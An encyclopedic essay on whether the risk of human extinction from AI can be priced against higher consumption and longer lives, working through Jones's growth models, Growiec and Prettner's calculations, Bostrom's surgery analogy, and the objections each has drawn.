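# Can the risk of human extinction be priced against higher consumption and longer lives?

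## What it means to put a price on a risk of extinction

Pricing extinction risk, a problem in both economics and moral philosophy, means asking whether people may accept some probability that all humans die in exchange for a benefit, such as higher consumption or longer lives, and if so at what rate. For example, would you accept a 1% chance that everyone dies in return for doubling everyone's income if they survive? Someone who would accept at 1% but refuse at 20% has a price in the economist's sense, which is a finite rate of exchange between a chance of extinction and a benefit. Economists have calculated such rates for advanced AI, which might bring faster growth and better medicine but might also kill everyone. Some critics dispute the numbers. Others think that no such number exists, or that even if it did, it would not settle whether to take the risk.

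Extinction risk here means the probability that all humans die. Existential risk also covers a permanent collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. Surveys often ask about existential risk, or about something less severe than extinction, so what their percentages mean depends on the wording of the question.

### Why the question is live

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause the deaths, within a five-year period, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. A catastrophe of that size could still fall far short of extinction. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance of such an event by 2100 was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid, meaning that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive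 and physical tasks.

The best-known wording that mentions extinction comes from a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. According to its *FAQ*, the group contacted around 20,000 authors from six leading AI publication venues, and 2,778 responded. One version of its question asked for the probability of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, points out that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, used almost the same wording with 89 people at a Harvard talk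 on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but told them to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer before the talk was between 40% and 60%, though the audience was not a random sample.

Some people in the AI industry have estimated the probability of extinction itself. In September 2026, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

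The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) came close to asking for a price in a survey of people with US national-security experience, which began collecting answers on 30 April 2026. Nearly a quarter of respondents had served in government for 20 years or more, according to IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*. The survey compared each respondent's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe with the threshold they would set for pushing ahead to keep US leadership in AI. IST reported in *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that 61% put the chance at or above their own threshold.

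### From small risks to the value of a statistical life

Economists price a risk of death by what people give up to reduce it, such as the extra pay workers forgo when they choose a safer job. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one more of them would survive. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the payment divided by the cut in risk, here $100 ÷ 0.00001 = $10 million. The life is called "statistical" because nobody knows whose death the money prevents.

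US government agencies routinely use a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million or more in their safety policies, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) notes in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* Jones applies the same rate to AI. At $10 million, cutting a person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 is worth $100, so cutting it by 1 in 100 is worth $100,000. US output per person is around $85,000 a year, so by this calculation an average American would give up more than a year's income to avoid a 1% risk of death. The sum is large because it protects all the years that remain, perhaps 40 or more. A VSL of $10 million equals about 180 years of average consumption.

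A risk of 1 in 100 is large for this method, because the VSL measures the rate at which people trade money for small changes in risk. Someone who has already paid $50,000 for safety has less money left and is less willing to part with the next dollar, so people would pay less for a large cut in risk than the VSL multiplied by the size of the cut. The method underestimates the compensation people would require to accept a large risk, as in the offer of doubled incomes, because that sum grows faster than the risk does. Applied to certain death, a VSL of $10 million gives absurd results. It implies that a person would pay $10 million to avoid dying, though few people have that much, and would agree to die in exchange for the same amount, which is just as implausible.

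The VSL also does not measure what a life is worth. It rises with income because people with more money can pay more for the same safety, which does not mean that their lives matter more. It leaves out much of the harm a death does to other people. People not yet born cannot pay for safety, so their interests count only if an economist adds them separately.

### Expected utility and the worth of a second income

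For large risks, economists use the theory underlying the VSL, under which the best option is the one with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a person, and the expected utility of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that life on the present income has a utility of 100 and life on twice that income 110, with the utility of being dead set at zero. The offer of twice the income at a 1% risk of death then has an expected utility of 0.99 × 110 + 0.01 × 0 = 108.9. That is more than 100, so accepting is the better option under this theory. The two options have equal expected utility when the risk is 1 − 100/110, or about 9%. This is the risk cutoff, the highest probability of extinction at which going ahead is still justified in a given model.

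A great deal hangs on the gap between 100 and 110. Economists usually assume diminishing marginal utility: each extra dollar does a person less good than the one before. A doubled income takes a poor family out of hunger and gives a rich one a bigger house. Jones uses a standard formula for this, u(c) = ū + c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), where c is consumption, ū is a constant that sets how much better it is to be alive than dead, and θ governs how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With Jones's baseline of θ = 2 the formula becomes ū − 1/c, and each doubling of consumption adds half as much utility as the doubling before it. Scaled to the invented numbers above, successive doublings look like this:

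| Doubling of income | Utility before | Utility after | Risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 110 | 9.1% |
| Second | 110 | 115 | 4.3% |
| Third | 115 | 117.5 | 2.1% |
| Fourth | 117.5 | 118.75 | 1.1% |
| Fifth | 118.75 | 119.375 | 0.5% |

A person with these preferences would accept a 1% risk of death for any of the first four doublings and refuse it for the fifth. Utility never reaches 120 in this example, so no income would justify a risk above 1 − 100/120, or about 17%. The ceiling does not limit the value of extra years of life in the same way, which helps explain why Jones's earlier work on AI and growth found relatively large risks worth taking if AI also reduces mortality.

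The VSL drops out of the same theory. Take a person with wealth w and a probability p of dying, whose expected utility is (1 − p) × u(w). A small cut in the risk, of size d, adds d × u(w). A small payment m takes away (1 − p) × m × u′(w), where u′(w) is the utility of one more dollar. The person is just willing to pay when the gain equals the loss, and rearranging gives

VSL = m/d = u(w) / [(1 − p) × u′(w)].

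The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the utility of being alive divided by the utility of an extra dollar. Greater wealth raises the first and lowers the second. As people grow richer, they therefore have more to lose from a gamble with their lives and less to gain from another rise in income.

### One person's risk and everyone's

This arithmetic is the same for a risk to one person and a risk to everyone. The offer could take two forms. In one, each of eight billion people has an independent 1% chance of dying, while in the other there is a 1% chance that everyone dies and otherwise no one does. Survivors' incomes double in both cases.

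Suppose each of 8 billion people faces a 1% chance of death and a 99% chance of a doubled income, with the outcome decided either by a separate draw for each person or by a single draw for everyone. The two gambles are identical ex ante, when judged by each person's prospects beforehand, and the expected number of deaths is 80 million in both. They differ ex post, when judged by what each person ends up with. Separate draws would almost certainly kill about 80 million people and leave more than 7.9 billion richer survivors, while a single draw would probably kill nobody but has a 1% chance of killing everyone.

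The value of a statistical life (VSL) is based on each person's risk of death before the outcome is known, so avoiding either lottery has the same value by this measure. Whether that is a fault depends on what one cares about. Someone who mainly wants there to be no victims may prefer the single lot, because it has a 99% chance that nobody dies, while someone who mainly wants humanity to survive will strongly prefer the separate lots. Jones models extinction from AI as a risk to the life of one representative person, just as economists modelled deaths in the Covid-19 pandemic, and this approach treats the two lotteries as equivalent.

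### Three objections that deny different things

Critics of such calculations make three complaints that are easy to confuse, each about a different part of the sum 0.99 × 110 + 0.01 × 0.

The most radical objection is that the survival of humanity and a higher income are incommensurable. They share no common scale, so the 110 and the 0 cannot go into one sum. If this is right, no price exists, but that is not by itself a reason to refuse the offer, because without a common scale there is no total that favors refusing either. Economists reply that people choose anyway, and that a choice between money and survival implies a price, which an observer can work out even if the chooser had none in mind. Jones gives the example of the pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Jones also says there is little sense that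 this amount was optimal. A critic can build on this by arguing that inferring a rate from a decision does not prove that the rate guided the decision, or that it should guide the next one.

Someone can also accept every number in the calculation and still object to taking the risk. Deontologists hold that the rightness of an act does not depend only on its results. Many of them believe in constraints, which are rules that forbid an act even when it would have the best results. For example, a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs. Now suppose a stranger slips a drug into your coffee that has a 1% chance of killing you and a 99% chance of doubling your salary. Even if the gamble is worth taking by these invented numbers, many people would say the stranger has wronged you, because you never agreed to it. On this view, the price of a risk can be correct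 without settling whether anyone may impose that risk. Threshold deontologists, however, hold that a constraint gives way once enough good or harm is at stake.

The remaining objection is to valuing extinction at zero, which counts only the loss of the rest of each living person's life. Critics who think extinction is worse than that point out that it would also prevent every later generation from existing. They can still accept expected utility, and Jones's model can include their correction through a term for the welfare of future generations, which the baseline calculation sets to zero. If −10,000 replaces the 0 in the example, the offer is worth 108.9 − 100 = 8.9, far below the 100 from declining it. The risk can still be priced, but the cutoff falls from about 9% to about 0.1%.

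People also disagree about how large the correction should be. On a person-affecting view, an act counts as better or worse only through its effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we do, so those who hold this view may leave out the lives that extinction would prevent. At the opposite extreme, some might give survival lexical priority, so that any probability of extinction outweighs any amount of consumption. Lexical priority rules out a finite price, as incommensurability does, but it still ranks refusing the risk above accepting it.

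Changing the offer helps show which objection a person holds. If every living adult agreed to the gamble, that would answer much of the objection about consent, although children and future generations would still not have agreed. It would not answer the objection to valuing extinction at zero. If the offer included a cure for every disease as well as doubled incomes, a critic who had replaced the zero with −10,000 would have to recalculate, and might accept. The cure would not answer a critic who thinks survival and income can't be measured on the same scale.

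## Charles Jones's growth models: how much extinction risk higher consumption could justify

The example of a doubled income at a 1% risk used invented utilities. Replacing them requires fitting the utility curve to choices people actually make about their own safety, and then specifying how much growth AI would bring and at what risk. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), later published in an economics journal as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), does this with two models. In both, a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who chooses for everyone, tries to maximize expected utility summed over all people. The planner has an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone.

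### How long to run the AI

In the first model, the planner decides only how long to leave the AI on. While it is on, consumption grows at a rate g, and each year brings a risk δ of extinction. After T years, consumption per person has risen from c0 to c0·exp(gT), and humanity has survived with probability exp(−δT). Jones simplifies by assuming that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. If humanity survives, consumption per person then stays at c0·exp(gT) for ever.

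The planner wants exp(−δT) × u(c) to be as large as possible. Leaving the AI on slightly longer adds g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar, and costs δ × u(c), because everyone might die. The best moment to stop is when the gain equals the cost, which gives

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / [c × u′(c)].

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones calculates its current value from the value of a statistical life. Spread over 40 remaining years, $10 million comes to $250,000 a year, and an average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. The rule doesn't depend on the size of the population, because everyone shares both the growth and the danger. It doesn't depend on the discount rate either, because the gains and losses both last forever.

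Jones sets g at 10% a year, five times the historical US rate, to be deliberately generous to AI, and first sets δ at 1%. With v at 6, another year of AI raises consumption by 10% and imposes a loss worth 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption, so the planner keeps AI running. As people get richer, v rises, and the loss equals the gain when v reaches 10.

How rich people are by then depends on the utility curve. Under log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If today's consumption counts as 1, the value of a year of life is v(c) = 6 + log c. It reaches 10 when log c is 4, so consumption has risen by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. For comparison, US output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. At 10% growth, the 55-fold rise takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those 40 years is exp(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction.

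With log utility, u(c) equals v(c), so this gamble raises the planner's expected utility only from 6 to 0.67 × 10 = 6.7, despite the 55-fold rise in consumption. If the same rise came in one step, the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 1 − 6/10, or 40%.

If utility instead follows the curve ū − 1/c from the previous section, the value of a year of life becomes v(c) = ūc − 1. Jones's 2023 paper writes γ for the exponent that section called θ, so this curve is the case γ = 2 and log utility is γ = 1. If ū is 7, v is 6 today and reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. Consumption takes four and a half years to rise that much, and the total risk over that time is 4%. Under log utility v grew with the logarithm of consumption, but here it grows almost in proportion to consumption, so further risk stops being worthwhile sooner.

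| Utility curve (δ = 1% a year) | Rise in consumption | Years of AI | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log utility (γ = 1) | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

If the AI is twice as dangerous, at 2% a year, the expected loss in the first year is equivalent to 2% × 6 = 12% of consumption, which exceeds the 10% gain. The planner then never turns it on, whatever the utility curve. Turning it on is worthwhile only if the annual risk is below 10/6, or about 1.7%. Jones calls the 1% and 2% figures "completely made up", yet under log utility, moving from one to the other reduces the time the planner would run the AI from 40 years to none. Nobody could use this model to set policy without knowing the annual risk far better than anyone does.

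Under log utility, the rule also implies, oddly, that the planner accepts more total risk when the AI is safer. At an annual risk of 0.5%, the planner would run the AI for 140 years and accept a 50% chance of extinction. As the annual risk shrinks towards zero, the total approaches 63%, because the planner runs the AI for so much longer. With γ = 2, the total never passes about 5.4%, however small the annual risk.

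### Deciding once, and the value of infinite wealth

Jones's second model avoids having to guess the risk. The planner either adopts the AI for good or never does, and δ now stands for a single probability that everyone dies at the moment of adoption. The model gives the risk cutoff, which Jones writes δ*:

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI, if humanity survives).

Welfare is the discounted sum of the utility of everyone alive. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The planner discounts the future by 1% a year after allowing for births. Together, deaths and discounting make each year count 2% less than the year before.

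With γ = 2, the sum can be done by hand. Infinite consumption would give people a utility of 7 forever, worth 7/0.02 = 350. Finite consumption growing at rate g lowers this total by 1/(0.02 + g). The reduction is 25 at 2% growth, which leaves 325, and about 8 at 10% growth, which leaves 342. The cutoff for extinction risk is therefore 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%.

Jones also considers a singularity, in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. This removes the shortfall, and welfare rises only from 342 to 350. The cutoff rises from 4.9% to 7.1%.

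| | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost log) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite wealth is worth so little here because utility has a ceiling, as in the example of repeated doublings. With γ = 2 the ceiling is 7, and an average American is already at 6. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, the planner would accept a risk of up to 1/7, or 14%, to reach the ceiling. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would close half of the gap anyway, after discounting later years, which halves the cutoff to 7.1%.

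When γ is 1 (log utility) or below, utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption gives infinite utility and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction to get it. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists mostly work with values of γ above 1. This result is a good reason to distrust unbounded utility in extreme cases, but it does not show how high the ceiling should be.

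A commenter on the LessWrong post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* objects that the caution is built into the model, because people who do not care much about enormously wonderful or terrible futures will not give up much to achieve or avoid them. The objection is fair for wonderful futures. With γ = 2, no amount of consumption could make a year of life more than a sixth better than an average American's year today, and the low risk cutoffs follow almost directly from that limit. The evidence for such a utility curve comes from people at ordinary incomes, and nobody has observed how much an extra dollar benefits someone 55 times as rich as an American. Consumption may also be too narrow a measure. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls models like Jones's indispensable, but argues that an objective made up only of consumption, utility or survival leaves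 out much of what would make life good once machines can do most human work.

### Trading lives for lives

The second and fourth columns of the table assume that AI also cures enough disease to halve the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, this raises welfare from 342 to 458 and the cutoff from 4.9% to 29%. A planner who took the 5% median from the AI Impacts survey as the risk of extinction would refuse the AI if it only made people richer, because 5% is slightly above the cutoff, but would accept it if it also doubled life expectancy.

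Jones's explanation is that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Extra consumption adds less and less utility as consumption rises, while an extra year of life adds a full year of utility. A summary of Jones's May 2023 lecture at Markus' Academy, a Princeton online seminar, describes the change as a move from "lives vs consumption" to "lives vs lives".

Growth hardly affects these higher cutoffs. Halving mortality lowers the discount rate on future utility from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a constant stream of utility a third more valuable. For that gain, a planner would accept up to a 25% chance of losing everything. This is why the cutoffs for γ = 2 and γ = 3 all lie between about 25% and 30%. With γ = 2, the cutoff would still be about 26% if AI halved mortality but left growth at 2%.

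Some of this gain goes to people who do not exist yet. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so when fewer people die the population grows faster, and the planner counts everyone in it. To check that this does not drive the result, Jones also describes a world where the same number of people are born every year and each lives for a fixed time. Doubling their lifespans doubles total welfare if the planner does not discount, so the cutoff is 50%. But longer lives still make the population larger, since twice as many people are alive at any time.

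In Jones's model, a planner who cares more about the distant future is more careful about extinction only if AI leaves mortality unchanged. If the discount rate, after allowing for births, falls from 1% to −0.45%, the highest extinction risk worth accepting for a singularity falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ = 2. The rate can be negative because a growing population adds to the weight of later years. The cutoff would reach zero if later years lost no weight. Over a long enough future, ordinary growth also brings people close to the ceiling on utility, so the gain from getting there sooner with AI is small compared with what extinction would destroy.

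If AI halves mortality, the same change in discounting raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. Later years lose weight at 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it, so a constant stream of utility is worth eleven times as much with AI. The 91% depends heavily on Jones's choice of a −0.45% discount rate, which almost cancels the new death rate of 0.5%. With a discount rate of zero, the cutoff would be about 52%, close to the 50% in the world with fixed births. In Jones's model, a planner who values future people highly would still accept that very large risk, because those people would live longer too.

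### Where to put the zero

These cutoffs all depend on placing death on the same scale as consumption. Jones assigns death a utility of zero and points out that any other number would work, since only the difference in utility between being dead and being alive matters. He derives that difference from the value of a statistical life, which the model applies to a large risk to everyone.

Growiec and Prettner (2026) show in *The Economics of p(doom)* how much depends on this step. They also have a planner compare growth with extinction. In their baseline, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The planner should then accept a risk of immediate extinction only if it is below 0.28%. With log utility and the same growth and discounting, the cutoff is 45%, and with γ = 2 it is about 0.001%, thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9%.

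Most of the difference comes from where utility is set to zero. Growiec and Prettner give death a utility of zero, as Jones does, but they also give zero utility to life at subsistence, the consumption below which people die, instead of fitting the curve to the value of a statistical life. Their cutoffs imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, subsistence would be less than a dollar a year. At γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Changing that value to 6 years of consumption while keeping all their other assumptions raises the cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%.

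Jones's figure is better supported, because it is at least based on what people pay for safety. But it is an American figure, and applying it elsewhere causes problems. With γ = 2, the utility 7 − 1/c falls below zero when consumption is less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Many people live on less than that. The function implies that they would be better off dead and that their extinction would be a gain, which is plainly wrong.

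Growiec and Prettner also consider later extinction. In their baseline, the planner would accept an AI that was certain to kill everyone, as long as it did so at least 196 years after taking over. This limit is equivalent to the earlier 0.28% figure. At a discount rate of 3%, everything after year 196 carries about 0.28% of the total weight, so losing all of it is as bad as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now. If instead the risk kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would never accept the AI.

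Growiec and Prettner then suppose that nobody can stop AI and ask how much consumption the planner would give up to make it safe. With log utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The same planner would accept a 45% risk to get this AI, but is willing to give up so much consumption because, at 30% growth, losing seven-eighths of it only sets people back about seven years. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Their calculation assumes that money can buy complete safety, whereas in Jones's 2025 paper on spending, the answer depends on how well the spending works.

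### One planner for everyone

Both papers treat extinction as many individual deaths that happen together, though Jones concedes that many people would be more cautious about a 10% chance of extinction than about the death of 10% of the population. Growiec and Prettner offer an evolutionary reason. Having children protects a family line against the death of one member, but not against the death of everyone. They suggest that a higher discount rate could stand in for this extra aversion to extinction, but this does not work for an immediate risk. In their own results with γ = 1.5 and 30% growth, increasing the rate from 1% to 3% makes the planner slightly less cautious, raising the cutoff from 0.22% to 0.28%.

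The planner also has to make one choice for people who would choose differently. Jones notes that poor people have more to gain from growth and would accept more risk for it. In the first model with γ = 2 and a 1% annual risk, everyone wants to stop when their own consumption reaches 1.57 times today's American average. Someone on half the average would want to run the AI for about 11 years, at a total risk of 11%. Someone on the average would want to run it for four and a half years, and someone on twice the average would not want to run it at all. Extinction would kill all of them, so running the AI for any length of time exposes some of them to a risk they would have refused.

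In practice no such planner exists. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to make the decision, and they suspect that these people fear extinction less than most. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that AI labs "do not internalize the risks to all of us", so their decisions leave out most of the harm they might do to others. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, replace the planner with competing firms. In their model, once the market is large enough, firms race to build human-level AI even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. A company's decision to push ahead therefore does not show that the benefits are worth the risk, even to the company itself.

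### What happens without AI

Jones aims to show how the answer changes with the assumptions, not to settle whether anyone should shut AI down. The paper leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the AI is less dangerous. Houlden extends the first model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a post for effective altruists. If the economy keeps growing at 2% with the AI off, the planner has less reason to turn it on and runs it for a shorter time. Houlden also lets the planner wait six months before using the AI, which lowers its annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only if utility flattens slowly and either the planner discounts the future little or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9%. Otherwise the loss from delayed growth outweighs the gain in safety.

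Jones's second model treats a world without AI as perfectly safe from extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to this setup. If dangerous technologies already exist, faster progress can reduce the total risk by bringing protective inventions sooner or by making people rich enough to want to pay for safety. They find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high. Below that rate, there is no tradeoff, because faster growth both raises consumption and lowers risk.

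This could change Jones's cutoffs a good deal. Suppose that humanity faces a 0.1% annual risk of extinction from other causes (an invented figure) and that AI would remove it. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, the cutoff would rise from 4.9% to about 9.6%. Growiec and Prettner doubt that the existing risk is that large. They expect humanity to survive a few hundred thousand years or more if it faces only natural dangers, and a tenth to a hundredth as long if nuclear and biological weapons are included. They also point out that AI could make those dangers worse, for instance by designing pathogens.

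A newer model, in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), keeps risk and cost separate instead of converting one into the other. In it, a regulator promises both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe, here an irreversible loss of human control, and to limit how late each advance in AI arrives. The numbers are based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. One policy that keeps both promises cuts it to 8% and costs customers 13% of the value of AI services over five years. A regulator who knew these numbers and chose this policy over full speed would still be putting an implicit price on the fall in risk of at least 13% of the value of those services.

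## Nick Bostrom's surgery comparison: extinction risk weighed against longer lives

Jones found that a planner would accept far more extinction risk for an AI that lengthens lives than for one that only makes people richer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves out consumption and weighs years of life directly against the risk of losing them. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people, though Bostrom chooses not to define it exactly. The paper shocked some readers because his earlier work had helped make the case that preventing extinction should be a global priority.

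### Surgery instead of roulette

Bostrom compares humanity's choice about building superintelligence to that of a patient with severe heart disease who could have a bypass operation. Without the operation, the patient has perhaps months to live. The operation might kill the patient at once, or it might give them many more years in better health. Bostrom thinks this comparison fits better than Russian roulette, which some critics use, because a person who refuses to play roulette goes on living as before. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and without some great change in medicine everyone now alive will die too.

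Bostrom first considers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average, roughly the gap between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, new medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good. At about 0.07% a year, that means a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or around 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

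(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Life after superintelligence might also be better, so Bostrom adds a weight for its quality. The table shows the resulting risk cutoffs, along with those for a medical advance that adds only 20 years of life.

| Remaining life expectancy if the launch succeeds | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
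|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The 97% depends on the 1,400 years, which nobody has evidence for. Bostrom calls the 1,400-year figure conservative, because superintelligence could also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill 20-year-olds. Even with only 20 extra years, the cutoff is several times higher than the 5% to 7% that Jones found for higher consumption alone with γ = 2.

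The formula also treats 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people would agree, since few would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. A later version of the model therefore makes each extra year worth less than the one before, using a typical estimate from health economics. This makes a life of L years worth L^0.74, so a person would still accept a 40% risk of death to double a fixed lifespan, and a 93% risk to extend it from 40 years to 1,400. The correction is small, and it has the same weakness as Jones's utility curve, because researchers estimated it from choices about ordinary lifespans and Bostrom applies it to lives many times longer than anyone has lived.

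### When waiting pays

A heart patient might put off the operation until a better surgeon is available. Bostrom likewise lets the planner wait while researchers make the AI safer, at the cost of the people who die in the meantime. In the basic timing model, 2.5% of people (1 in 40) die each year before the launch, and safety work cuts the extinction risk by a fixed percentage each year. The best moment to launch is when another year of deaths would cost as much as another year of safety work would gain. Rearranging Bostrom's formula gives the risk at that moment:

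x* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r + ρ).

Here m0 and m1 are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts future years. The planner launches once the risk has fallen to x*, or immediately if it is already lower. The waiting times below, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, are for an initial risk of 50%.

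| Annual cut in risk | x*, no discounting | Wait | x*, 3% discounting | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | 44% | Never launch |
| 1% | 69% | None | 37% | 29 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 15% | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years | 3% | 3.9 years |

Long waits are best when the starting risk is high and safety work makes slow but real progress. Waiting is pointless if that work achieves nothing, and a short wait is enough if it succeeds quickly. Discounting makes the planner more patient because it reduces the value of the extra years of life that a successful launch would bring. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life count as about 33 and 40 years count as about 18, so the cutoff with no safety progress falls from 97% to 44%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the cutoff would rise to 72%.

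The death rate in this model is too high, which makes waiting look worse than it is. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of eight billion. The model has three times as many people dying in the first year because it applies the same death rate every year, whereas most people now alive are young enough that their deaths are decades away. With the real death rate and a 10% annual cut in risk, x* falls from 19% to about 6%. A planner facing a 20% risk would then wait about ten years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's table. The 97% cutoff doesn't change, because it depends only on the average number of years people have left.

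The best date also differs from person to person. With the same 10% annual cut in risk and no discounting, someone with a 10% chance of dying each year from illness should want a launch as soon as the extinction risk is below 48%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate assumed for everyone after a successful launch, and so loses no life expectancy by waiting until ageing begins to raise that rate. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore make the launch date earlier.

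In more detailed models, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers can study a finished system. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. In one scenario, the AI takes five years to build, and safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year during that time. The best pause before using it is then about four months if the risk today is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice depends on a burst of safety progress that Bostrom argues is plausible but cannot measure, because no such system exists yet.

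### A deliberately partial analysis

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes a person-affecting view throughout and leaves future generations to later work. It also sets aside what Bostrom calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation. The paper does not recommend a policy. Its timing models omit, for example, the possibility that a badly run pause could push development towards less careful countries or become a permanent ban. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom adds that they would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may deserve some weight within a more complex view.

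In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician who has written on AI risk for years, calls this restriction "a kind of deniability clause". He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first. The complaint has some force, because Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" in the paper's conclusion without adding that this holds only if future generations don't count. In the working paper, it "becomes clear" that people alive today would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, while in the forum version this "becomes plausible". The weaker wording is the right one, because the claim depends so much on the assumed 1,400 years.

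### Killing 97% for certain

In footnote 21, Bostrom explains that x can stand for the expected share of the population that the launch kills, as well as the probability that everyone dies. A commenter on the forum version based an objection on this. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of people (about 7.8 billion) and give the other 3% (about 240 million) a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Averaged over everyone alive today, that is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years each, which is more than 40, so the launch passes the test.

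Almost everyone would find that monstrous. The commenter argues that a 97% chance of extinction is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the 240 million survivors could have descendants and extinction would leave none. If the certain killing is unacceptable, the worse gamble must be too.

Bostrom replied that the simple model was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, only that launching at that risk would raise life expectancy. This is a fair account of the mathematics, but the paper's table of these cutoffs is titled "Acceptable AI-risk". The commenter pointed out that the objection also applies to the later models. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best choice under the undiscounted timing model is to wait about nine years and launch at a risk of 32%. A 32% risk of extinction corresponds to the certain deaths of roughly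 2.5 billion people.

Bostrom also suggested that killing people chosen by lottery may be worse than letting technology advance, even if the results are equally good or bad. That would be a deontological constraint, and it offers limited help here, because launching a superintelligence is also an act that may kill people, and unlike a surgeon's patient, they have not consented.

Bostrom's other reply was that a lottery gives everyone the same chance beforehand but leaves some people dead and others with 1,400 years to live. Someone who thinks unequal outcomes are unfair could therefore reject the certain killing and still accept the gamble, in which everyone shares the same fate.

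### Whether everyone dying is worse than a share dying

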